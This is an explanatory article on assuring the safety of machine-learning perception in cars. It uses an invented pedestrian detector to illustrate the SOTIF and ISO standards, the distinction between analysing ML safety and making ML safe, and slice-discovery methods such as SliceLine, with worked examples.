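# Using machine learning to analyse the safety of machine learning components, as distinct from making them safe

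## How a perception system can be unsafe without being broken

In machine learning, developers give an algorithm many examples, and it adjusts a program until the program's outputs fit them. Carmakers use it for perception, which means turning signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of what surrounds the vehicle. A part of a system that got its behaviour this way is called an ML component. When such a component helps decide whether a car brakes, its makers have to show that the result is acceptably safe. They can also use machine learning to analyse the component, which is different from making it safer. Both kinds of work have to deal with the fact that learned perception can put people in danger even when every part of the system does exactly what its makers built it to do.

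### An invented car

Suppose a car has one camera behind the windscreen. Twenty times a second, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) processes the camera image and outputs a list of boxes around supposed pedestrians, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards boxes that score below 0.5. If a remaining box lies in the car's path and the gap is closing too fast, the car automatically brakes hard. The driver remains responsible for the driving. This system and its numbers are invented.

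The system's makers specify it for use on city streets at up to 60 km/h, in daylight, at dusk and under street lamps, when there is no snow. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), an ODD can cover place, time and surroundings, as well as facts about the system itself, such as its speed and the range of its sensors.

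### No specification to check against

An engineer can check conventional brake software almost line by line against its specification, such as a requirement to release the pressure if a wheel slows faster than a given rate. The pedestrian detector can't be checked this way. Its code is simple arithmetic repeated many times, and it recognises pedestrians using weights learned in training, which no programmer wrote. Instead of a specification, it has a collection of labelled images.

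In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argues that engineers cannot list the correct output for every possible input in any but the most trivial applications, so the missing specification cannot be fully written afterwards. His example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", which is hard to test against because it leaves open whether a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, or a child half hidden behind a parked van. Burton proposes that engineers define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of concealment the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. For the invented car, the refined requirement might be to detect every person on foot inside the ODD who is within 40 metres and at least half visible, and never to miss the same person in more than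 five successive frames.

A requirement of this kind has the form of a contract. In Burton's notation, it asks that for every input *i*,

A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

where A is the set of assumptions (the image comes from inside the ODD, the lens is clean), M(*i*) is what the ML system outputs, and G is the guarantee that the output must meet. Nobody can prove this for every image that a camera might deliver. Even the assumptions stay rough, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out: engineers can list kinds of weather and road, but at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. So the makers test a sample and infer the rest.

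### What an average leaves out

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector decide beforehand to accept it if it finds at least 98 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set. It finds 9,900 of 10,000, or 99 per cent, so it passes. Now suppose that only 400 of the 10,000 appear at dusk, and that all 100 misses are among those 400. The detector misses one dusk pedestrian in four. If dusk accounts for 15 per cent of the pedestrians the car meets on the road, compared with 4 per cent in the test set, the detector finds 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.75, or 96.25 per cent, of the pedestrians on the road, which is below the makers' 98 per cent threshold.

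In Burton's formal account, the failure rate that matters weights each input by its probability of occurring in the operational design domain. Testers can measure only the number of failures divided by the number of tests, which treats all inputs as equally likely. Since nobody fully knows the real distribution of inputs for something as varied as traffic, any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. A larger test set reduces the statistical error but doesn't help if the set has too few scenes at dusk.

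How often a system fails is also only part of its risk, which in safety engineering combines the probability of harm with its severity. A miss at 15 metres can kill, while one at 60 metres is usually harmless because there is time to recover. An average gives both misses the same weight. So does ordinary training, because standard loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors while it learns, weight every example equally, as Abrecht and colleagues note. Developers can correct for this by weighting dangerous cases more heavily or including more of them, but they first have to know which cases are dangerous. The timing of misses matters too, because thirty missed frames in a row leave the car without a detection for a second and a half, whereas thirty scattered over an hour do no damage, since the next frame makes up for each miss.

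### From a dark coat to a collision

The standard for dangers of this sort is ISO 21448. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The definition rests on a causal chain, which is easiest to follow through a single case.

Just after sunset on a November afternoon, a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of the invented car, which is travelling at 50 km/h. An unlit hedge is behind her. The fading light, the coat and the hedge together make up the **triggering condition**, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour.

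A triggering condition has an effect only if the system has a weakness. Here, the detector is poor at finding figures that barely stand out from their background, and this is its **functional insufficiency**. ISO uses the term for both performance insufficiencies, which are limits on what the technology can do, and insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps in what the makers asked for. The detector's weakness is the first kind. The car would also have the second kind if its makers had never thought to require detection at dusk. Burton also looks at why a trained model has such a weakness, and the reasons include limited training data and an unsuitable architecture. In the invented car, very few of the training images showed dusk.

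The condition and the weakness together produce an **erroneous output**, which ISO calls an "output insufficiency". The network draws a box around the woman but gives it a score of 0.3, so the system discards it. This happens in thirty successive frames.

**Hazardous behaviour** is a property of the whole vehicle, not of the network. The car travels about 21 metres towards a person in its path, without slowing, in the second and a half before the score rises above 0.5. About 9 metres then remain, but the car needs about 12 to stop, even if the brakes engage instantly.

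Whether the hazard leads to **harm** also depends on the people involved. An attentive driver would have braked, but this one is looking at the navigation screen, and the car hits the woman at roughly 25 km/h. ISO treats the hazard created by the vehicle's behaviour as the source of the harm, and the woman's presence and the driver's failure to take control as contributing factors.

A mechanic could take the car apart afterwards and find no defect. The camera produced the correct image, the processor calculated correctly, and the brakes worked as soon as they received the command.

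An error by the detector does not always create a danger on the road, because the chain between them can be broken at any step. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring the car to stop for a different sign that also requires stopping. The output is wrong, but the car still stops. A second sensor can also break the chain. If a radar reported the woman independently, the camera's weakness would lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in the radar. ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency.

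False detections can cause harm through the same chain as missed ones. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Lowering the invented car's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would therefore not be enough to make it safe, because the car would detect the woman at dusk but also brake for more shadows, with traffic close behind.

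Before the accident, nobody at the company knew about the dusk problem. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), the work the standard describes is to evaluate and reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Dusk was an unknown hazardous scenario. Engineers can retrain a network for dusk or restrict the ODD to daylight, but only after someone has found out that dusk is the problem.

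### Malfunctions, and the older standard

The same woman could instead have gone undetected because of a malfunction. A corroded connector might have cut off the camera, a memory fault might have corrupted the weights, or a programmer might have swapped the image's height and width. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers such random hardware failures and systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. The draft text of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* states that it does not address the nominal performance of these systems. A detector that works as designed but misses one in four pedestrians at dusk is therefore outside the standard's scope.

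The division between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but separates the two because their remedies differ. A technician can replace a connector and a programmer can correct swapped axes, but the dusk problem doesn't come from a faulty line of code. The boundary with cybersecurity is also unclear. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, yet Abrecht and colleagues use it to analyse an adversarial patch, a pattern that makes a network miss a stop sign, and treat the patch as an ordinary triggering condition.

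### The documents that safety engineers produce

Safety engineering produces a set of work products called safety artifacts. A weakness in a detector matters to a safety engineer because of how it relates to these artifacts.

A hazard analysis lists the ways the vehicle's behaviour could hurt someone and rates each one. An entry for the invented car might be "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". Under ISO 26262, the analyst rates severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can still avert the harm). The combination gives either an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. For example, life-threatening injury, medium exposure and a normally controllable situation give level B.

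A feature rated QM under ISO 26262 can still have a SOTIF hazard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and asked what happens if perception wrongly judges a road suitable. Their ISO 26262 analysis gave a QM rating because the driver remains in charge, but their SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injury. They assumed, and did not measure, that the remaining risk was too high, so the case is evidence of a gap between the two classifications but gives little indication of how dangerous the feature is.

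A safety requirement states what a part must do, or must never do, to keep a hazard under control, such as the limit of five successive missed frames. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In the invented car's tree, the top event is "no braking for a pedestrian", which follows from either "brakes do not respond" or "no detection for more than five frames". The latter requires both "low-contrast figure" and "detector weak at low contrast". A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The car's safety case could argue that its emergency braking is acceptably safe on city streets at dusk, with dusk test results as part of the evidence.

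### Where the standards stand

These standards are all under revision as of December 2026. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still current, and ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. A new edition of ISO 26262 is further along. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of its Part 8 opened on 14 October.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 was written mainly with neural networks in mind, though ISO 21448 does name machine learning among its concerns. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills in the detail. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The document extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies, but leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards. Because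 AI applications vary so much and change so quickly, ISO judged it impossible to set detailed requirements for process or product. It instead built the document around principles for an assurance argument that each project makes for itself.

ISO/PAS 8800 is still in print, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO has dropped an earlier plan to reissue it as a two-part specification and now plans to follow it with full international standards. On 7 October, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and the second part covers general requirements, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning.

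The current ISO specification has a chapter on how much confidence to place in the software developers use to build AI models. But according to its scope statement, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods, and a learned model that searches for a pedestrian detector's weaknesses is one of these tools.

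## Two roles for machine learning, and how to tell them apart

Suppose two teams had worked on the invented car's pedestrian detector before the accident. One team trained a second model to find common features in the images where the detector had missed someone, and wrote a report identifying them as dusk and dark clothing. The other team noticed that the detector's confidence scores were too low. It fitted a correction to a set of labelled images and built it into the car's software, which now applies it to every score. Both teams learned from data and would describe their job as safety, but only the second team changed the car.

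### What the two terms mean

**ML-for-safety** is the use of machine learning to analyse the safety of an ML component. The aim is to find functional insufficiencies and link them to safety artifacts, such as an entry in the hazard analysis or a claim in the safety case. This requires an analysing model as the tool and a component under test, such as the pedestrian detector. The term excludes an engineer's manual review of a hundred missed pedestrians, because the review uses no machine learning. It also excludes a model that forecasts brake pad wear, because brake pads are not an ML component.

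**Safety-of-ML** covers measures that make an ML component, or the system around it, behave more safely. Developers can calibrate the component, adjusting its confidence scores to match how often it is right, or filter its outputs before the rest of the car acts on them. These measures needn't involve learning; for example, a few lines of ordinary code can discard any "pedestrian" detected above the rooftops.

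The definition mentions the surrounding system because a detector can't be safe or unsafe on its own. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, considered the idea of a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction. In their view, safety belongs to the whole system, and engineers can measure a component's performance but not its safety.

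The same algorithm can play either role. Engineers can use a network that recognises unusual images to search a test set for scenes worth studying, or install it in a car to reject the car's detections in unusual scenes.

### Three tests

Three questions usually distinguish the two roles. Does the work produce knowledge or changed behaviour? Who uses the product, a safety engineer or the running system? Would the deployed system behave differently if someone removed it?

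The search through the missed pedestrians produces knowledge, in the form of a claim that could be true or false: the detector misses one pedestrian in four at dusk, and most of those it misses wear dark clothes. A safety engineer might use this to write a requirement for low-contrast figures or ask for more tests at dusk. The analysis itself doesn't change the detector, so deleting the analysing model and every copy of the report would not affect which pedestrians the cars on the road brake for.

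The score correction helps produce the car's behaviour. It is a small function that turns one number into another, and the braking software uses the result. If boxes with a raw score of 0.4 contain a pedestrian 60 per cent of the time, the correction raises their score to 0.6. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the car can brake for them. Without the correction, the car would ignore these boxes.

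The question about removal is only about taking the product out of the finished system and leaving everything else in place. Suppose the dusk report had persuaded the makers to collect new images and retrain the detector. If they had never commissioned the report, they would be selling a different car, but the retraining changed the detector and the report was only the reason for it. If the question also covered changes made because of a report, almost all analysis would count as a change in behaviour, since engineers analyse things in order to act on the results.

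In both examples the three answers agree. They can conflict for retraining and for learned runtime monitors, which judge a component's output while the system is running. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors of this kind.

### Machines that wear out

Much of the older literature on machine learning and safety is about predicting failures in ordinary machinery rather than analysing machine learning components. Xu and Saleh (2020) reviewed this work in *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications*. It often covers estimating how long a part will last, detecting faults and planning maintenance, for things like aircraft engines, batteries and railway track. In one of their examples, Islam and Kim trained a classifier to sort the sounds of bearings into seven kinds of fault and one normal condition. In another, Zhao and colleagues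 identified faults in solar panels with 99 per cent accuracy, although less than 2 per cent of their data had labels.

A bearing diagnosis resembles ML-for-safety because it gives a maintenance engineer knowledge, but the two analyse different things. A worn bearing sounds different from a new one, so a model that has learned the normal sound can flag the change. The invented car's detector has the same weights as when it left the factory, and it is working normally when it gives the woman at dusk a score of 0.3. It makes little sense to ask how much useful life the detector has left, because its weakness was there from the start. To find that weakness, an analyst has to compare the detector's outputs with what was really in front of the camera. Waiting for abnormal readings might never reveal it. The same general techniques, such as grouping similar cases, can still be used in both fields.

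Xu and Saleh also briefly discuss safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and its designers add constraints so that, for example, a drone doesn't crash repeatedly while learning to fly. Here, they write, "the reverse relationship holds", because safety considerations shape the learning algorithm. In their conclusion they apply the word "reverse" to the reliability and safety of ML systems in general, and leave that topic for a separate publication.

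This early pairing comes close to the phrases "ML-for-safety" and "safety-of-ML", though it doesn't establish who first contrasted them. It also differs from the pair defined above. In Xu and Saleh's scheme, machine learning is either used for the safety of engineered systems, mostly conventional ones, or is itself what needs to be safe. In the narrower sense of ML-for-safety, machine learning is both the tool and the thing being examined.

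### A survey with an empty overlap

The following year Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, put numbers to a similar division. They suspected that researchers were putting more effort into building machine learning into safety-critical systems than into checking whether the results were safe. To find out, they went through the 2015–2020 output of sixteen conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning. They looked for titles that combined a word such as "safety", "risk" or "assurance" with a machine learning term, and added relevant papers they already knew of. This left 140 papers, which they sorted into three classes:

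- machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 38 papers
- the safety of systems that contain ML components, 36 papers
- machine learning as a means of analysing the safety of systems, whether or not these contain ML components, 74 papers

The figures add up to 148 because some papers belong to two classes. Design shares some papers with analysis and a few with the safety of ML systems. Askarpour and colleagues write that, despite a possible relationship between analysis and the safety of ML systems, "there is not a single work that treats them both".

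A paper that treated both would use machine learning to analyse the safety of a system that contains machine learning, which is close to the definition of ML-for-safety. The survey therefore suggests that safety researchers had hardly begun on it by 2020. But the search depended on titles, so it would have missed a paper about finding a vision network's errors if the title used "testing" or "robustness" rather than "safety", unless the surveyors already knew the paper. The result reflects what researchers presented as safety work more than which techniques existed.

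The counts need some caution, because Askarpour and colleagues' breakdown by research community gives different totals, with 41 for design, 41 for the safety of ML systems and 76 for analysis. They don't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, analysis is roughly twice the size of each other class, but the difference between 38 and 36 papers is too small to mean anything. Analysis made up 51 of the 80 entries for the safety community but only 11 of the 53 for the machine learning community, where design was the largest class with 23.

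The surveyors were surprised to find nearly equal numbers of papers on design and ML safety, and called the result "too good to be true". They suspected that their search had missed many design papers, because such papers don't focus mainly on safety or describe their systems as safety-critical. So they searched two transport conferences, where they considered safety inherently important to the work, using only machine learning terms. They found no papers on the safety of systems containing ML in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple in the other conference. They concluded that, if these venues were representative, almost all the car industry's effort was going into design or into using machine learning to evaluate safety.

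### What has appeared since

Standards writers and safety researchers have since brought the two roles together. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists three ways AI can relate to a safety function, meaning a function that brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. AI can carry out the function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design and develop the function.

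The same document grades uses of AI by their effect on the final system. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Two further levels cover AI that is not part of the safety function. The invented detector would fall under level A, since it triggers the brakes, and the model that searched through its misses would fall under level B. The grading resembles asking who uses the product, but it doesn't exempt offline tools. Where existing standards only partly cover a technology, the document calls for suitable extra requirements at both levels.

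BSI, the British standards body, describes a draft follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it. Designing and developing a component is not quite the same as analysing it, though verifying it comes closer.

Researchers have begun to discuss the analyst's role as a separate problem. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants mostly discussed how to make systems with ML components safe, but also considered AI as an additional tool for safety engineers. The participants thought engineers should use it wherever it helps, but warned against relying blindly on its results. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) develops this worry into a theory of how a machine-written analysis can narrow the thinking of the engineer who starts from it.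 The theory covers autonomous vehicles and other physical AI systems, so it concerns using AI to analyse the safety of AI, the combination missing from the 2021 survey.

### Names that blur the line

None of this has settled the vocabulary. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, use one term for analysis and improvement alike. HAD stands for highly automated driving, and a DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers. The authors, who worked at the parts maker Valeo and at Volkswagen, begin with five insufficiencies of such networks:

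- Lack of generalisation: accuracy drops when the images differ from those in training. The invented detector's trouble at dusk belongs here.
- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input, such as a squashed insect on the lens or a pattern that an attacker has designed, upset the output.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can say exactly which features of an image led to a decision.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports things that can't be right, such as a pedestrian in a physically impossible place. Sämann and colleagues also put unwarranted confidence under this heading.
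- Lack of efficiency: the network needs so much time or memory that the car's hardware may have no room for a second one as a backup.

Their remedy is a set of "safety mechanisms", which covers both methods for analysing a network and steps that use the analysis to improve it. The list follows the development process, so calibration appears near heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to the network's decision. An expert looking at heat maps might discover that a detector relies on only part of a pedestrian's body and will probably miss people when something hides that part. This finding is useful, but it doesn't itself improve the detector. By the three tests, the heat map belongs with analysis and calibration with safety-of-ML. But a heat map that an expert reads by eye isn't ML-for-safety, which would need a learned model to do some of the analysis, such as sorting thousands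 of heat maps into groups.

The broad term is reasonable because Sämann and colleagues want to reduce insufficiencies, and analysis is normally a step towards that. Listing both kinds of work together makes sense for planning a development project, but the list shouldn't be read as a measure of how far the risk has fallen, because some of the entries haven't reduced it. The five insufficiencies also differ in whether they can cause a failure directly. Poor generalisation can make a detector miss someone, while poor explainability can't do so by itself but makes it harder to find out why the detector missed her.

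Project names can mislead too. Fraunhofer IPA's *ML4Safety* describes a joint project of several institutes in Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation. The project aims to verify that machine learning is fit for safety-critical functions, although its name suggests using machine learning to analyse safety. Its partners want to minimise the remaining failures by combining design methods, analysis techniques, simulated tests and runtime mechanisms. They therefore work on both analysis and improvement, but they are trying to establish the safety of ML.

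The distinction between safe AI and safe use of AI sounds similar but is a different one. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, contrast making an AI component trustworthy in itself with arranging a system so that nobody's safety depends on it. In their example, a car has cameras and AI image analysis. The AI can run the adaptive cruise control to give a smoother ride, while radar or lidar with simple rules handles collision avoidance. The designers then don't have to prove the AI safe, although the safety function may step in too often if the AI behaves oddly, which is a nuisance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, discuss the same contrast and favour safe use.

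Safe AI and safe use both fall under safety-of-ML. Retraining the hypothetical detector until it finds people at dusk would be an attempt at safe AI, and handing the emergency braking to a radar with fixed rules would be safe use. Either would change what the car does when someone steps off the kerb. They differ in whether the protection goes in the component or around it, and this distinction doesn't cover whether anyone uses machine learning to find out what the car needs protection from.

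### A weakness found is still there

After the dusk report comes out, the detector still misses one in four pedestrians at dusk. The makers will have to test whatever remedy they choose. If the project plan marks the problem as closed once someone has identified it, pedestrians remain as exposed as before, and the company is arguably in a worse position because it now knows about the problem.

The opposite mistake is easier to make, because a measure that works gives people a reason to stop looking. Suppose the second team checks its corrected scores and finds 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.3, of which 300 contain a pedestrian, which is perfect calibration. But 50 of the 1,000 boxes come from dusk scenes, and 40 of those 50 contain a pedestrian. At dusk, then, a score of 0.3 means that a pedestrian is there four times out of five, yet the car still discards the box, which could be the one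 containing the woman in the dark coat. The correction works as designed, and the check doesn't reveal the problem at dusk because it averages over all conditions. To find the problem, someone has to check the dusk scenes separately, which requires either already suspecting dusk or having a method that can identify it.

Mistakes in the two kinds of work also show up differently. If the score correction is wrong, the car brakes for shadows or fails to brake for people, and a road test might reveal the mistake. If the analysing model overlooks the dusk problem, the car drives exactly as it did before, but the engineers have more confidence in it and may feel justified in testing it less.

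## Finding the kinds of images on which a detector fails

If the makers of the hypothetical car don't already suspect a condition such as dusk, they have a folder of missed pedestrians and don't know what the misses have in common. **Slice discovery** automates the search for weak slices, which are subsets of the data that someone can describe and on which the component under test does markedly worse than its average.

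Suppose the makers retrain the detector with more dusk images and test it on a new, harder set of 10,000 pedestrians. It misses 500 of them, or 5 per cent. A useful slice of the test set has a description that fits pedestrians the detector found as well as ones it missed. The 500 misses alone have a miss rate of 100 per cent by definition, so the makers learn nothing new from listing them. But the detector also misses 80 of the 400 pedestrians who are partly hidden at dusk, or 20 per cent. The makers can't look this up, because their labels give only the position of each pedestrian, not the light or what was in the way.

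*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) distinguishes "slice-then-tag" methods, which group the images and then look for words to describe each group, from "tag-then-slice" methods, which describe every image and then search the descriptions.

### Grouping the images first

A neural network can turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. Each image is then a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and an algorithm can search for regions where the detector's errors are concentrated.

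*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its embeddings from networks such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place a picture close to a fitting caption. It then fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the points as coming from several overlapping clusters. The model uses each image's position, its true label and the component's prediction, so the images in a cluster tend to look alike and the component tends to make similar errors on them. Because text and images share one space, Domino can then describe a cluster using phrases that lie close to it.

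To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they knew of a weak slice, for example because they had made one kind of image rare in the training data. Although every slice had a simple name, Domino identified only 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35 per cent of the cases.

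Detectors pose an extra difficulty because one street scene can contain a dozen pedestrians, some found and some missed, and an embedding of the whole scene mixes them together. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each detection separately, along with a window twice its size that shows the surroundings. In one example, a car detector reported a car where there were three barrels, and the larger window showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. The system clusters only the errors, leaving out isolated ones, and then adds the correct detections close to each cluster to give a rough error rate for the group. To explain an error, one language model generates questions about the image, and a second model that can process images answers them. After up to ten rounds, the first model summarises the answers.

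### A convincing group can be a false lead

People have to interpret the groups, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do so correctly. Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise everyday objects and gave 15 computer science students sets of 20 images. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of the network's errors. For each set, the students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

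They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of the descriptions checked, 73 per cent were correct for Domino's sets, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot's and 35 per cent for sets of random errors. Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each set, and at least one description differed from the others for three quarters of the sets from the two algorithms.

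More troubling, Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how coherent a set looked, meaning how many of its images fit the description, and whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61 per cent for all descriptions of sets from the two algorithms.

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, and also 5 per cent of the 1,000 who carry umbrellas. The test set still contains 50 missed pedestrians with umbrellas. An algorithm that looks for dense groups of errors can present 20 of them, and engineers who see these will probably blame the umbrellas, though the detector misses other pedestrians just as often. To avoid this mistake, engineers can label every pedestrian with an umbrella, including the 950 the detector found, and compare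 the group's miss rate with the average. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label the dataset according to a criterion that an engineer writes.

### Starting from the operational design domain

If the makers are going to label whole groups anyway, they can choose the labels before they look at any errors. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, using attributes that safety experts could take from the operational design domain (ODD). They argue that because a car's safety case refers to the conditions in its ODD, a weakness stated in the same terms can be used in it directly, and developers know which images to collect.

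The method needs three inputs: test images in which people have marked the objects, a description of the ODD as a list of dimensions with a few possible values each, and the component's performance on each object, reduced to right or wrong. For pedestrians, Gannamaneni and colleagues used gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion (whether something hides part of the person) and size as dimensions. The invented car's list would also need lighting. The method doesn't need access to the component's internals, so it also works on a detector bought from a supplier.

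Few datasets record clothing colour or blur, and labelling thousands of pedestrians by hand is expensive. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP for most of the labelling. CLIP is a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data that people can apply to many tasks. It compares the picture of a pedestrian with a phrase for each value of an attribute, such as dark or bright clothing, and the closest phrase becomes the label. CLIP needs no special training for this task.

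Gannamaneni and colleagues cut each pedestrian out of the scene so that CLIP wouldn't label the surroundings, and dropped pedestrians who take up few pixels. They argue that neither CLIP nor a person can label such small figures reliably, that people far from the car are often less urgent, and that size affects detection so strongly that it would hide the effects of everything else. But the filter can also remove someone close to the car if a parked van hides most of her, so a weakness in detecting such people would be harder to find.

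The result is a table with a row for each pedestrian, a column for each attribute and a column for the component's error. This turns the search for failures in images into a search over a table, for which good algorithms already existed.

### Searching the combinations

One of these algorithms is SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) developed for tabular data. It first computes the error rate for each value, such as "dusk", then for pairs such as "dusk and partly hidden", then for triples, and so on. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single slices and 144 pairs, or 162 in all. With hundreds of columns there are far more combinations, so the original algorithm skips any that cannot reach the top of the list. For instance, if only 20 pedestrians are at dusk, no pair that includes dusk can contain more than 20 pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues omitted this shortcut because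 their tables were small enough to try every combination. In their experiments on real images, they went no further than pairs.

SliceLine ranks the slices by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small size:

score = *a*(*e*<sub>S</sub>/*e* − 1) − (1 − *a*)(*n*/|S| − 1)

Here *e*<sub>S</sub> is the error rate in the slice, *e* is the overall error rate, *n* is the number of images (or, for a detector, pedestrians), and |S| is the number in the slice. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the error rate counts compared with the slice's size. The full dataset always scores 0. Gannamaneni and colleagues set *a* to 0.95, as Sagadeeva and Boehm did in most of their experiments.

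For the 400 pedestrians partly hidden at dusk, the error rate is four times the average and the whole set is 25 times the size of the slice, so the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 24, or 1.65. Suppose the test set also contains 50 crouching people, and the detector misses 20 of them. Their error rate of 40 per cent is eight times the average, but the whole set is 200 times the size of this slice, so the score is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 199, or −3.3.

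| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score with *a* = 0.95 | Score with *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at dusk | 400 | 20% | 1.65 | 2.73 |
| Crouching | 50 | 40% | −3.30 | 4.94 |

SliceLine reports only slices with a score above 0, so it would not list the crouching pedestrians, even though the detector is twice as likely to miss them. Raising the weight from 0.95 to 0.99 would rank them first by score, but SliceLine would still exclude them because it requires a slice to contain at least 32 examples and at least 1 per cent of the data, which here is 100 pedestrians.

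There are good reasons to prefer large slices. Fixing the dusk slice can remove up to 80 misses, compared with 20 for the crouching slice. Small slices also more often look bad by chance, and *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that a search through many slices will turn up some that do. But chance is an unlikely explanation for 20 misses among 50 people when the average miss rate would give two or three.

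The more basic problem for safety work is that the score, like an overall average, does not account for how severe a miss is or how often the situation arises on the road. Crouching people, for example, may be rare in the images because the test drives avoided residential streets. The weight and the minimum size therefore determine which dangers an engineer sees, and the makers should justify both as they would a test's acceptance threshold. A separate search for small slices with very high miss rates would be an easy precaution.

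### How wrong labels hide a weakness

The scores above assume that every label is right. Suppose CLIP labels 400 pedestrians as partly hidden at dusk, but only 240 of them, or 60 per cent, really are. The other 160 belong to the rest of the test set, where the detector misses 420 of 9,600 people, or 4.4 per cent. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's errors, the miss rate in the labelled group is

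0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4.4% ≈ 13.8%

so the weakness looks about a third smaller than it is. The SliceLine score drops further, from 1.65 to 0.46, because the penalty for size stays the same. A somewhat milder weakness would have disappeared from the list.

Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this dilution. Let *p* be the share of pedestrians with the label who really belong to the slice, and *q* the share of those without the label who really don't. If *o*<sub>in</sub> and *o*<sub>out</sub> are the observed error rates with and without the label, then under the same assumption of independence the true error rate in the slice is

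*e*<sub>S</sub> = (*q* *o*<sub>in</sub> − (1 − *p*) *o*<sub>out</sub>) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

In the example, *p* is 0.6. The 160 people CLIP missed are among the 9,600 without the label, so *q* is 9,440/9,600, or 0.983. The formula recovers the rate of 20 per cent from the observed rates of 13.75 and 4.64 per cent.

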